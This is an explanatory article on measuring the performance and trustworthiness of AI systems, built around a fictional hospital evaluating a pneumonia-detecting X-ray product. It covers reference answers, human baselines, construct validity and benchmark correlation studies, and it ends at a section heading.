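# Measuring the Performance and Trustworthiness of AI Systems: Ground Truth, Human Comparison and Valid Tests

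## What measuring an AI system involves

Measuring an AI system, usually called evaluation, means giving it tasks under known conditions, recording what it does, and drawing a conclusion about how well it works and how far people can rely on it. Developers evaluate systems to find faults and compare versions, buyers to choose a product, and regulators to decide what may go on the market. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), treats testing as a way to provide evidence that a system meets an organisation's goals while keeping its negative effects small. When NIST published the draft in August 2026, it was still asking for public comments on how to define the basic terms of AI measurement. Several of those terms change meaning from one document to the next, so it helps to define them first.

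In this example, a hospital is considering an AI product that flags pneumonia on chest X-rays. The hospital has 1,000 X-rays to test it on, 100 of which show pneumonia. The product either flags an X-ray or does not. The hospital, the product and all their results are fictitious, but the studies named alongside them are real.

### The model and the system

The hospital would buy a system, which contains a model. For *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) screened 896 academic papers and reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, and found that the two terms were poorly distinguished. A single OECD memorandum from 2024 defines an AI model in five different ways. They propose that a model consists of an architecture (the arrangement of calculations) and trained parameters (the numbers set by training), and that a system consists of a model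 plus other components, including an interface that takes in inputs and gives out results. For example, ChatGPT in early 2023 was a system that ran on the model GPT-3.5. *Recital 97* of the European Union's AI Act makes much the same distinction, in that a model becomes a system only once someone adds further components, such as a user interface.

In the hospital's case, the model takes in an image and returns a number between 0 and 1. The rest of the system fetches the film from the archive, rescales it, and compares the model's number with a cut-off to decide whether to put a flag beside the patient's name on the radiologist's list. If the supplier lowers the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.3, the system will flag more films even though the model hasn't changed. A score for the model alone therefore may not hold for the whole system.

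The components added to a model can greatly affect how the system behaves. Sun and colleagues describe the case of AlienChat, a Chinese chat application whose developers were convicted of producing obscene material. The court faulted the system, whose components had elicited the material, and cleared the underlying model. Testing the model alone might well not have revealed the problem.

### The parts of a test

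An *item* is one question, case or task in a test. Here, each item is one of the hospital's films and the question of whether it shows pneumonia. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of items with a rule for scoring the answers. A *metric* is the rule that turns the scored answers into a number. Accuracy, the most familiar metric, is the share of items the system answers correctly, so a product that is right on 930 of the 1,000 films has an accuracy of 93%.

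The 93% figure does not show which 70 films the system got wrong, or why. The main complaint of the position paper *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) is that evaluators routinely discard individual answers once they have the total, although faulty items and unintended shortcuts come to light only when someone examines those answers one by one. To show that keeping them is practical, the paper compiles more than 10.7 million responses to over 160,000 items.

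The hospital marks each answer right or wrong by comparing it with a *reference answer*, which is the answer on record, such as "pneumonia" in the radiologist's original report. The *ground truth* is the actual condition of the patient's lungs, whether or not anyone found out what it was. The two usually agree. But if 20 of the 1,000 reference answers are wrong, a product that is always correct would score 98%, while one that matched every reference answer, including the 20 wrong ones, would score 100%.

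Much of the literature uses "ground truth" to mean the record itself. *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, defines the term as the value attached to a labelled item and notes that this value need not match the real world. In *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), NIST adopts a definition of accuracy as closeness to "the true values or the values accepted as being true", which covers both the truth and the record. The difference matters in practice to readers of test results because nearly every published accuracy figure measures agreement with a record.

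Evaluators also can't tell from a score of 93% whether the task was hard, so they often compare it with a *human baseline*, the measured performance of a stated group of people on the same items under stated conditions. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes giving people the same instructions, answer format and tools as the AI system, and drawing them from a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. Such a sample suits a test of general abilities, but it would be of little use to the hospital, which wants to know how the product compares with radiologists.

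A human baseline depends on the test conditions as much as on the choice of people. Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HumanVQA*, asked people the same questions about pictures under several conditions. Participants answered 66.9% correctly when they saw the picture for 80 milliseconds and then read the question, and 81.0% when they read the question first and could look at the picture for as long as they liked. Of the 20 AI models given the same questions, 13 scored above the first figure but only 6 scored above the second. Kang and colleagues also checked 101 reports that introduce benchmarks of this kind and found that 52 gave no human baseline.

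### What a score is evidence of

Someone who wants the length of a table lays a tape measure along it. People agree on what length is, and the tape registers that and nothing else. "Reasoning" and "safety" offer nothing to lay a tape against. An evaluator sees only answers, and has to infer the property from them. The property that a test is meant to measure is its *construct*, and a score is evidence about the construct, of better or worse quality. (Temperature is also inferred, from the expansion of a liquid in a tube, but physicists have a well-tested theory of why the liquid expands. Nobody has a comparable theory connecting exam questions to reasoning in a machine.)

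The inference has several steps, and each can fail separately. *Position: Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) borrows an account of these steps from political science. An evaluator starts with a broad idea that people understand differently, narrows it to an explicit definition, builds an instrument to fit the definition, and applies the instrument to get a measurement. The paper's main example is text that demeans social groups. The evaluator picks certain groups, defines demeaning text by particular patterns of language, such as equating a group with an animal or a disease, and then has people count those patterns in a system's output. If the definition leaves out common slurs, the measurement would miss much of what it was meant to capture, even though the counting could be perfect.

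Safety is also difficult to measure because a test directly shows only how a system responds to the prompts used. If a system gives no dangerous answers to 500 test prompts, the evaluator must still argue that it would respond safely to others. People often leave out that argument when they repeat the result. In *The Benchmark Trap*, Branford and Kraft (2026) complain that limited technical performance comes to count as evidence of "reasoning" or "safety" in public discussion.

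A model can score highly on a benchmark of questions about chest X-rays without being able to read X-rays. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) trained a small text-only language model on the public questions of ReXVQA, a large benchmark of this kind, with the images removed. On held-out test questions, it outscored every leading image-reading model they compared it with and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. It could pick the right answers from the wording of the questions and regularities in the benchmark.

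Running such a test again would not have exposed the problem, because a test can be repeatable without being valid. *Repeatability* is the degree to which a test gives the same score when someone runs it again. *Validity* is the degree to which the score supports the conclusion people draw from it. *Construct validity*, more narrowly, is the degree to which a score reflects the construct and not something else. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) audited medical models and found one that answered Yes to every question about a film, whatever the film showed. One block of 452 questions asks only about findings that are present, so a program that always answers Yes scores 100% on it every time. That score is repeatable, but it does not show that the program can detect abnormalities. Lotfinia and colleagues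 exposed this by keeping the question and swapping in another patient's film for which the correct answer was the opposite, and the model still answered Yes.

Repeatability is worth having because a score that varies widely from run to run is poor evidence. Writers often call this property of a test "reliability", but they use the same word for a property of the system. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), for instance, applies it both to AI systems and to evaluations, whose rankings can shift with the choice of tasks or judge. It is clearer to reserve *reliability* for the degree to which a system does its task correctly every time someone asks.

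### Performance and trustworthiness

Performance is how well a system does its task, as measured by some metric. Trustworthiness is the set of properties that justify relying on the system, including reliability, safety, security, privacy and fairness. Good performance is necessary for trustworthiness but not sufficient.

Two products that both score 95% on the hospital's 1,000 films can differ greatly in reliability. Suppose the first is right on the same 950 films every time and wrong on the same 50, while the second has a 95% chance of being right on any film at each reading, independently of earlier readings. If the hospital runs every film ten times, the first product will be right all ten times on 950 films, and the second on about 599, because 0.95¹⁰ is about 0.599. However, running a film again will never reveal one of the first product's errors. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*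 (Rabanser et al., 2026) divides reliability into consistency, robustness to changed conditions, predictability of failure, and safety.

An average can also hide the fact that most errors affect one group. Suppose that 200 of the films come from one group of patients and that 40 of a product's 50 errors are on those films. The product is then right for 80% of that group and almost 99% of everyone else, but its overall accuracy is still 95%. Accuracy can hide security flaws too. If an attacker can make a flag disappear by altering a few pixels in the image file, the hospital has a serious problem that the score on unaltered films won't show.

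Ordinary benchmarks cannot detect some failures. Asadi and colleagues asked leading models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, questions about images they had deliberately left out. On average, across 20 kinds of question, the models confidently described the missing image more than 60% of the time. If an upload failed in a hospital, the same behaviour could produce a plausible finding for an image the model never received. A benchmark that supplies an image with every question cannot detect this behaviour, however many images it includes.

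NIST considers a system undesirable if it is accurate but opaque, secure but unfair, or secure and transparent but inaccurate. How much each property matters depends on the use. A hospital where a radiologist reads every film anyway can tolerate more pneumonias missed by its AI system than one where unflagged films wait until the next day.

### The questions the hospital must answer

Before the hospital can decide about the product, it has to settle a series of questions, roughly in this order:

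1. What should the test show? Finding pneumonia on a film and getting sick patients treated sooner are different claims, and they need different tests.
2. Which films really show pneumonia, and how does the hospital know that there are 100 of them?
3. What should it do with films on which experts disagree, or for which nobody can establish the answer?
4. How should it score the answers, given that a missed pneumonia and a false alarm do different harm?
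5. Which version and settings of the product should it test, and could the supplier have used the same films in training?
6. Which radiologists should read the films for comparison, and with how much time and information about the patient?
7. How much of the result could be chance, with only 100 cases of pneumonia?
8. What evidence would it take to believe a supplier who claims that the product equals or outperforms radiologists?
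9. Does the product stay correct, safe, secure and fair when films are poor, patients differ or someone tries to deceive it?
10. Do the results on 1,000 stored films hold up on the wards, among hurried staff and new patients?
11. What do risk frameworks and technical standards ask the hospital and the supplier to document?
12. Taken together, what does the evidence justify: buying the product, trying it under supervision, or leaving it alone?

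## Deciding what the test should show

Suppose the hospital has too few radiologists to read every chest film on the day of the X-ray. It is considering sending the films that the product flags to a radiologist at once and leaving the rest until the next morning. A false alarm would then take up a few minutes of a radiologist's time, while a missed pneumonia would leave a sick patient untreated overnight. The hospital therefore most needs to know how many pneumonias the product misses. If it instead wanted a second opinion on films its radiologists had already read, it would need to know how many pneumonias the product finds that the radiologists overlooked. Overall accuracy measures neither of these. A product could miss 70 of the 100 pneumonias and still be 93% accurate.

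### From a decision to a set of films

The hospital can now state a claim precise enough for a test to refute. In *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, Reynolds (2026) describes both test results and the claims people base on them in terms of five things: the object tested, the population of cases, the conditions, the outcome recorded and the period. The table below lists these for the test in the supplier's brochure and for the claim the hospital needs.

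| | Test in the brochure | Claim the hospital needs |
|---|---|---|
| Object | The model alone | The whole product at its current cut-off |
| Population | Films from three teaching hospitals | Films of adults in this hospital's emergency department |
| Conditions | Clean image files | Films as the archive delivers them, including bedside films |
| Outcome | Accuracy | The product flags at least 95% of pneumonias |
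| Period | Last year | The next six months |

The phrase "detects pneumonia on chest X-rays" would describe both columns, even though they differ in every row. The brochure could therefore be entirely accurate and still not support the hospital's claim.

The hospital also has to define "pneumonia" in the claim. The word can mean an infection in the patient's lungs or the signs of one on the film, and an early infection may leave no visible signs. If the hospital means infection, the test will count some misses that no reader of the film could have avoided, but if it means visible signs, the test will leave out sick patients whose films look clear. For this routine, visible signs are the better construct, because a radiologist reading the film on the same day would also have only the film to judge from. The hospital should write the definition down so that nobody later mistakes 95% of visible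 pneumonias for 95% of patients with pneumonia.

The hospital then has to choose the films. A random draw from last year's emergency films would include the faint, blurred and badly positioned ones that the product will be used on. The collection the hospital uses to train junior doctors is the easiest source, but whoever put it together probably picked clear examples. Pneumonia may be rare among the emergency films, so the hospital might randomly draw 100 from those with pneumonia and 900 from those without.

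The hospital should also look for ways the product could get the right answer without detecting pneumonia. If staff use a portable X-ray machine for the sickest patients, the product could score well just by recognising that machine's images. The hospital can check this by counting how often the product flags portable X-rays that show no pneumonia.

### Evidence that a test measures its construct

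A test can look right and still not measure what it should. A model that saw no images beat the models that did on ReXVQA, which looks like a test of reading X-rays. Researchers therefore look for evidence beyond a test's appearance, and they take much of their vocabulary from psychology, where nobody can observe a trait such as extraversion directly.

*Content validity* is the degree to which a test's items cover all the important parts of the construct. AIME, an American mathematics competition, bars calculators, so its questions use numbers that are easy to work with by hand. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) points out that a benchmark made of AIME questions would not predict how well language models perform on problems with larger numbers, which give them trouble.

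*Convergent validity* is the degree to which a test agrees with other tests of the same construct. MATH and FrontierMath are both benchmarks of mathematics problems. Kearns (2026) explains in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that a model that scores above average on one should also score above average on the other.

Agreement between tests of the same construct proves little on its own, however, because a strong model may do well on everything. *Discriminant validity* is the degree to which a test agrees less closely with tests of other constructs than with tests of the same construct. If MATH scores correlated as strongly with history trivia scores as with FrontierMath scores, it would be hard to argue that either mathematics benchmark measures mathematical ability in particular.

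*Predictive validity* is the degree to which a score forecasts something that matters outside the test. In Reynolds's example, a law firm wants to know whether a legal benchmark predicts the quality of research memos drafted by AI systems. The firm would run several systems on the same requests and check whether those with higher benchmark scores made fewer serious errors. Studying a single system wouldn't work, because its benchmark score is the same for every request and so can't explain why only some of its memos go wrong.

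### What benchmark developers do

Few developers collect this kind of evidence thoroughly. Bean and colleagues searched 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, published between 2018 and 2024 (from 2020 for three of the conferences). They found 2,189 with "benchmark" and either "LLM" or "language model" in the title or abstract. They then used an AI model, GPT-4o mini, to screen out papers that did not introduce a benchmark of the right kind, which left 522. Twenty-nine expert reviewers checked those by hand, kept 445, and answered the same questions about each.

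Of the 445 papers, 78.2% defined what their benchmark was meant to measure. The reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions to be contested, so only about two in five benchmarks had a stated definition that was widely agreed on. A contested definition isn't necessarily a fault, since people may never agree on what "harmlessness" is, but a developer who adopts one of several meanings should say which.

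Developers often chose items for convenience. In 12.3% of the papers, they used only data that was easy to get, and in 42.6% they reused at least some data from existing benchmarks. Only 17.1% of the papers drew any items at random from a defined set of tasks, and fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, such as writing a working database query. To compare the models' results, 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests. Only 53.4% offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to.

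These percentages are approximate, despite the decimal places. Two reviewers independently assessed 46 of the papers, and their agreement averaged 0.524 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The review also left out benchmarks that companies release without a conference paper. Still, the 16.0% figure for statistical testing is so low that the conclusion would hold even if the figure were off by a large margin.

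Bean and colleagues recommend that benchmark developers define the phenomenon they want to measure, measure only that, choose representative items, and disclose the limits of any data they reuse. They also recommend preparing for contamination (test items getting into training data), using statistics to compare models, analysing errors, and justifying the benchmark's construct validity.

The paper applies this advice to GSM8K, a popular benchmark of school mathematics word problems. GSM8K's developers stated what they wanted to measure and said that the difficulty came from both reading comprehension and logical reasoning. Bean and colleagues recommend that they measure how much each contributes. A model can also fail by getting the arithmetic wrong. The developers gave their own model a calculator, but a fairer solution would be to accept a mathematical expression as the answer and have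 the scoring program evaluate it. Models have done markedly worse on newly written questions of the same kind, which suggests contamination. Bean and colleagues conclude that GSM8K is generally a valid test of school mathematics, but that anyone who uses it as a test of logical reasoning needs to justify that use further.

### Do benchmarks with the same label agree?

Documentation shows only what developers considered. To find out what benchmarks measure in practice, Desai, Truong and colleagues ran 53 language models on 56 benchmarks (*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, 2026). Seventeen were capability benchmarks, covering reasoning, knowledge, comprehension and summarisation. The other 39 were safety benchmarks, covering refusal of harmful requests, over-refusal of harmless ones, safety detection, ethics, privacy, unsafe behaviour and bias. The researchers had to assign these labels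 themselves because developers described their aims in so many different ways.

They left eight benchmarks out of the main analysis. Four no longer separated the best models from the middling ones. On the other four, the ranking depended on whether a model followed the required answer format. One of these, bAbI, required a single-word reply, but 52 of its 1,000 items had two-word reference answers, such as the route "west north". Forty-seven of the models scored zero on all 52.

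Desai and colleagues used Spearman's rank correlation to compare how each pair of the remaining 48 benchmarks ranked the models. The correlation is 1 if two rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. If a benchmark's label describes what the benchmark tests, two reasoning benchmarks should rank models more similarly than a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark do.

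#### Item response theory

Rankings use only each model's total score. To use the individual answers as well, Desai and colleagues turned to *item response theory*, a set of statistical models from educational testing. An older approach, classical test theory, takes an item's difficulty straight from the share of test-takers who get it right. Item response theory estimates the difficulty of the items and the ability of the test-takers together. In the simplest version, the one-parameter model, the chance that a model answers an item correctly is

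P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the item's difficulty, and exp(x) means e raised to the power x. The name refers to the single parameter, b, that describes each item. When ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. A model with an ability of 1 has an 88% chance on an item of difficulty −1 and a 27% chance on an item of difficulty 2.

The formula gives each model only one ability. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* cautions that evaluators need to check that a single ability drives most of the answers. Desai and colleagues tested this assumption on pairs of benchmarks, drawn from the 37 whose items are scored right or wrong. They hid a fifth of the answers and tried to predict them in two ways, first with a single θ per model for both benchmarks, then with a separate θ for each. If separate abilities predict the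 hidden answers much better, the two benchmarks probably measure different things.

They measured prediction quality by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher predicted chance of success than a randomly chosen wrong one. The table shows the average gain in AUC from using separate abilities.

| Pair of benchmarks | Gain in AUC |
|---|---|
| Both knowledge | 0.002 |
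| One reasoning, one knowledge | 0.011 |
| Both reasoning | 0.016 |
| Same capability label | 0.012 |
| Same safety label | 0.032 |
| Both refusal | 0.021 |
| One refusal, one over-refusal | 0.062 |

#### What the comparison found

Safety benchmarks with the same label often ranked models quite differently. Many correlations among benchmarks of refusal, safety detection and bias were close to zero or negative. The average correlation between benchmarks with the same label was 0.29 lower for safety than for capability. Treating the two benchmarks in a pair as measuring separate abilities also helped explain individual answers more when the pair shared a safety label than when it shared a capability label.

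Capability benchmarks had the opposite problem. When summarisation was excluded, two benchmarks with different capability labels agreed as closely, on average, as two with the same label. In the table, a single ability describes a reasoning benchmark paired with a knowledge benchmark slightly better than it describes a pair of reasoning benchmarks. Benchmarks like these are therefore weak evidence that a model is stronger in reasoning than in knowledge.

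Some safety tests seem to track general capability. Rankings on ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe-behaviour benchmarks were more closely related to rankings on capability benchmarks than to rankings on benchmarks of other safety concepts. The margin was only 0.04 on average, but earlier work by Ren and colleagues (2024), which Desai and colleagues cite, also found that many safety benchmarks correlate strongly with general capability.

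This could happen with WMDP, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions that test hazardous knowledge of biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. A model that knows more chemistry will tend to look more dangerous on it, whether or not it would help anyone make a weapon. Refusals also make the scores harder to interpret. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 666 of the 1,000 WMDP questions that Desai and colleagues gave it, and they scored each refusal as a wrong answer. A low score could therefore mean that a model lacks the knowledge or that it declines to share it, which are different reasons to think it safe.

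The benchmarks did clearly distinguish refusal from over-refusal. Models that were good at refusing harmful requests tended to be bad at answering harmless ones, with an average correlation of −0.42. This shows that the method can detect a distinction when the benchmarks contain one. It also shows why a refusal score needs an over-refusal score beside it, since a model that refused everything would get a perfect refusal score.

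How a benchmark was scored also affected the rankings. Desai and colleagues tried to predict how closely each pair of reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks would correlate. They distinguished three formats: multiple choice, free answers that must match a reference exactly, and free answers that an AI model grades. Sharing a format had a coefficient of 0.275, compared with 0.138 for sharing a concept. When they distinguished only between AI grading and everything else, the coefficient for format rose to 0.526 and the effect of concept disappeared.

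This result is less certain than it looks from the numbers. In that group, every benchmark with AI grading tested refusal, and only one refusal benchmark used another format, so a regression has little data for separating the effect of AI grading from the effect of testing refusal.

The bias benchmarks give separate evidence that test design matters. The correlation between gender bias and racial bias scores from the same benchmark was, on average, 0.72 higher than the correlation between scores for the same kind of bias from different benchmarks. Models prone to one kind of bias may well be prone to the other, which could explain why the two scores from one benchmark are correlated, but not why two tests of gender bias agree so little.

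Desai and colleagues then looked at BBQ, a widely used test of social bias. One item says that Maria and John often go to the gym together, then asks which of them is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model that picks John may be relying on a stereotype, or it may be reasoning badly. Across the 53 models, accuracy on BBQ correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks (a difference of 0.15, 95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23). BBQ also has a separate bias score, but developers more often report accuracy. BBQ was the only bias benchmark reported at the release of GPT-5 and of Claude Sonnet 4.6, so readers could have mistaken better reasoning for greater fairness.

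Most of these results do not depend on the age of the models. Desai and colleagues repeated the analysis separately for 27 models released before October 2024 and 26 released later. Eight of their nine main results held in both groups. The gap in agreement between capability and safety benchmarks was wider among the newer models, at 0.38 compared with 0.21.

### Does a many-sided concept explain the disagreement?

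Desai and colleagues do not take weak correlations as proof that safety benchmarks are badly made, because safety may have many aspects, and what counts as safe can depend on the task, the user and the standards people apply. They compare safety with the Apgar score, which doctors use to assess newborns by adding up scores for five signs, including pulse and skin colour. These signs need not be correlated, and a low correlation between pulse and colour would be no reason to abandon the score.

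The comparison supports the individual benchmarks more than it supports their labels. The Apgar score works because doctors know what the five signs are and check all of them. A benchmark that covers only one side of refusal but is labelled "refusal" is more like a pulse reading labelled as an Apgar score. Its questions may be excellent, but a buyer who sees "refusal: 90%" can't tell which side the figure covers, and has little reason to expect a similar result from another refusal benchmark.

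Some of the disagreement may come from how Desai and colleagues grouped the benchmarks. Their "safety detection" group, for example, includes one benchmark that its developers describe as a test of "safety discrimination capabilities" and another described as a "content safety" dataset. Narrower groups might have produced stronger correlations, but the groups were broad because the developers' descriptions were inconsistent and often vague, which is the weakness that Bean and colleagues found in the documentation.

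The many sides of bias could explain why two bias benchmarks disagree, but not why accuracy on BBQ correlates with reasoning ability or why results depend so much on benchmark design. General ability and the method of testing explain those findings better. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not control for general ability and recommend doing so in future work.

### Separating ability from model size

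Models that do well on one test tend to do well on others, partly because some models are much larger than others. Kearns tried to separate the effect of size from particular capabilities, using 4,395 openly available models from a public leaderboard. The scores came from 19 parts of BIG-Bench Hard, whose puzzles range from tracking shuffled objects to detecting sarcasm.

The parts all correlated with one another, at 0.64 on average. Kearns then estimated how much of each score size alone could explain, using a three-parameter version of the item response formula:

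P(correct) = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

The additional parameter c is the chance of guessing correctly, which is 0.2 for a question with five options. The parameter a determines how steeply the chance of success rises with ability. Kearns applied the curve to a model's average score on each part and replaced θ with the logarithm of the model's number of parameters. Size explained between 12% and 52% of the variation, depending on the part. After Kearns removed the effect of size, the average correlation fell to 0.48. Size therefore explains some, but far from all, of the tendency to do well on everything.

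The next step was factor analysis, a search for a few hidden quantities that could account for the correlations among many scores. A standard analysis produced one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the variation the factors explained. Earlier researchers had called a similar factor "Artificial General Ability". Kearns argues that it is mostly a stand-in for model size, and proposes a statistical model in which size influences several distinct capabilities through an S-shaped curve. In this version, the three largest factors account for 41%, 36% and 14%, and correspond roughly to simple counting and parsing, tasks that need an intuition for meaning, and keeping track of several steps.

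The thesis gives a reason to doubt that accounting for size broke up the dominant factor. Kearns also fitted a version with the S-shaped curve but no term for size, and it produced almost the same three factors, at 41%, 37% and 14%. The change in the shape of the curve therefore seems to explain most of the breakup. Size also explained less than half of the variation in the original dominant factor, so that factor represents more than the number of parameters.

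Kearns tested the new model by using it to predict scores on parts it had not seen. The model had a smaller error than a rival method on 12 of the 19 parts, and a smaller average error (1.156 compared with 1.473), but that difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.637). Both methods had clearly smaller average errors than predictions from size alone (3.561).

Buyers should compare models of similar size where possible. If a new "reasoning" benchmark ranks models almost exactly by parameter count, it gives buyers little new information.

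### Combining results from different studies

Even a valid benchmark provides only part of what a decision requires. A score is the share of test items a system passed, and nobody has established how to convert that into a share of an ability. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) makes this point about benchmarks for AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps. A score of 82% does not show that an agent has 82% of the intended capability. The paper also rejects replacing 82% with a lower figure, because no number is justified when nobody has assessed the link between score and capability.

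People often combine studies to support a claim that no single study establishes. Reynolds argues that two sound results do not automatically justify a conclusion drawn from both, and gives a hypothetical example. In one study, a model answers 90% of legal questions correctly when given the relevant documents. In another study, of a product that finds its own documents, lawyers catch 99% of the invented citations in its drafts. Together, these results do not show that the final memos are reliable. If the product's search misses a decisive court ruling in 20% of requests and the lawyers do not search again, a fifth of the memos will contain a serious error. Both original figures would still be true, because neither study measured missing rulings.

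Something similar happened when companies advertised legal research tools as free of hallucinations (false or unsupported statements) because the tools drew on trusted legal databases. Reynolds cites a study by Magesh and colleagues that found hallucinations in more than 17% of queries for tools from both LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters. The companies had inferred what the tools would produce from how they were built, without publishing any measurements of the output.

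A chain can fail even when the studies match in all five respects that Reynolds lists. Suppose one study shows that the hospital's product misses 10 of 100 pneumonias. Another study, of several products on the same films, shows that radiologists who read the unflagged films the next morning find 90% of the pneumonias the products missed. Multiplying the two miss rates suggests that the product and the radiologists would both miss only 1 pneumonia in 100. But if this product is good, the cases it misses may be the faintest, and radiologists might find only 4 of those 10, leaving 6 undetected. The 90% is still correct as an average across the products, because weaker products miss many obvious cases that radiologists find easily.

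Adapted to the hospital, Reynolds's formula for the correct calculation is

P(escapes everyone | S) = P(product misses it | S) × P(radiologist misses it | product misses it, S)

where S is the product's benchmark score and the vertical bar means "given". The shortcut leaves S out of the last term. That is safe only if, once a product has missed a pneumonia, its benchmark score gives no further clue to whether a radiologist will miss it too.

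The hospital can avoid the chain of argument from the benchmark by testing the whole routine on a sample of its own films and counting the pneumonias still undetected after the morning reading. Reynolds calls this replacement, because direct evidence replaces the argument. The trial could support a decision about this product without showing that the product has any general ability to read X-rays. To learn whether published benchmark scores are a good guide to choosing among products, the hospital would have to run several products on the same films.

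## Establishing the correct answers

To count the cases of pneumonia a product misses, the hospital needs a record of which films show pneumonia. Test developers usually get their reference answers from one of five sources.

| Source | Cost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Physical measurement or later outcome | Extra procedures, or a long wait | It may measure something slightly different, and many cases never get one |
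| Expert judgement | Hours of specialists' time | Experts overlook things, and experts with the same training may make the same mistakes |
| The item's author | A fee or prize for each item | Often nobody else works through the answer |
| Crowd labels, from many non-experts paid by the task | Seconds of cheap work per item | Workers guess, or pick the best of several poor options |
| Program tests, which run a piece of code and check what it does | Almost nothing per run, but a lot to write well | They reject correct code or accept incomplete code |

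For some tasks the choice is easy. Anyone testing rain forecasts can wait a day and read a rain gauge. But no instrument can measure whether pneumonia is visible on an X-ray, so the hospital has to choose among imperfect substitutes.

### Three possible references for an X-ray

The cheapest source of correct answers for X-rays is the radiologist's original report, which already exists for every film. In *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography*, Duggan, Reicher and colleagues (2021) measured how consistent single readings are. They had six radiologists, in two separate panels of three, read each of 1,100 chest X-rays from five hospitals in India. The findings they looked for included airspace opacity, a white patch that often indicates pneumonia. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 means the readings are completely unreliable, two individual radiologists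 agreed on opacity at 0.44, while the majority votes of the two panels agreed at 0.62.

The panels then discussed their disagreements anonymously online. This made no real difference for opacity (0.61), but it raised agreement on fractures from 0.64 to 0.74, because radiologists who had overlooked a broken rib usually accepted it once a colleague pointed it out. Discussion therefore helps more when someone has missed something than when everyone sees the same patch but disagrees about what it is.

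A panel of three would have to make 3,000 readings of the hospital's 1,000 films before any discussion. The study measured only agreement, so it doesn't prove that panels are right more often, since two panels could both mistake the same shadow for pneumonia. But when two radiologists disagree about whether a patch is there, one of them is wrong, so a reference based on single readings must contain a fair number of errors.

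A later laboratory result does not depend on anyone's reading of the film. However, a blood or sputum test looks for a germ, and it can find one in a patient whose film is clear or find none in a patient with obvious pneumonia. The radiologists who set the reference answers for *Deep learning computer-aided detection system for pneumonia in febrile neutropenia patients* used laboratory results along with scans and medical records, but they counted a case as pneumonia whether or not the laboratory had identified a germ. The hospital's claim is about visible signs, so even a perfect laboratory test would be the wrong reference for it.

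A CT scan comes closer because it shows the lungs in much more detail. In *Default-threshold operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system*, radiologists used CT to decide whether an abnormality was present, then recorded whether it was also visible on the ordinary X-ray. This method fits the hospital's definition well, but doctors order CT scans mainly for patients who are very ill or hard to diagnose, so X-rays with a matching scan are not typical.

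Strict labeling rules can also distort a test. *Human–machine partnership with artificial intelligence for chest radiograph diagnosis* counted a film as pneumonia only if the radiologist on duty had reported pneumonia, the patient had received antibiotics, and both a later scan or X-ray and a follow-up visit showed improvement. It counted a film as clear only if the radiologist had reported no pneumonia, a CT scan within a day confirmed this, and the patient had received no antibiotics. These rules left 20 films with pneumonia and 30 without. The labels are probably very accurate, but the rules excluded every pneumonia that the first radiologist missed. A hospital that wants a second opinion on its radiologists' readings cares most about those missed cases, and this test can't measure performance on them.

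The most practical choice for the hospital is to have three radiologists read each film separately, without seeing the product's output, and to take the majority view. Where CT scans exist, the hospital can use them as a check. A majority vote always produces an answer, even when the radiologists disagree for good reasons. The next section discusses this problem.

### How wrong reference answers change a score

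Suppose that 5% of the reference answers are wrong at random, and that a product's true accuracy is a. With only two possible answers, the product can get a mark in two ways. It can be right where the reference is right, or wrong where the reference is also wrong. So

measured accuracy = 0.95a + 0.05(1 − a)

If 5% of the reference answers are wrong, a perfect product scores 95%. When there are only two possible answers, a product that is truly 90% accurate scores 86%, with 85.5 points from correct answers that match correct references and 0.5 points from wrong answers that match wrong references. Label errors therefore lower both scores and shrink the gap between the products from 10 points to 9. With many possible answers, a wrong answer will seldom match a wrong reference, so the 90% product scores about 85.5%.

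If the hospital knows the error rate, it can work backwards. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) gives a general version for human graders who make mistakes. If they mark a correct answer as correct with probability s, and a wrong answer as correct with probability f, then

measured accuracy = s·a + f(1 − a), and so a = (measured accuracy − f) / (s − f)

With s = 0.95 and f = 0.05, a measured 86% is corrected to (0.86 − 0.05) / 0.90 = 90%. The correction is only as accurate as the estimates of s and f, so someone still has to check a sample of the labels.

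The record's errors have a far larger effect on the figure the hospital needs, the share of pneumonias that the product flags. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 films show pneumonia, and the record is wrong on 5% of those and 5% of the rest. It will list 5 of the pneumonias as clear and 45 of the 900 clear films as pneumonia. That makes 140 films listed as pneumonia, only 95 of them correctly. A perfect product would flag only those 95 of the 140, so it would appear to find just 68% of pneumonias and would fail the hospital's 95% requirement.

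All this assumes that the product's mistakes are unrelated to the labellers' mistakes. Suppose instead that the hospital's radiologists tend to report old scars as pneumonia, which makes 50 labels wrong. A product trained on the same radiologists' past reports could have learned to flag scars too. The hospital could then buy the worse product, because it could match all 1,000 labels and score 100%, while a product that correctly ignored the scars would score 95%.

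### Label errors in older test sets

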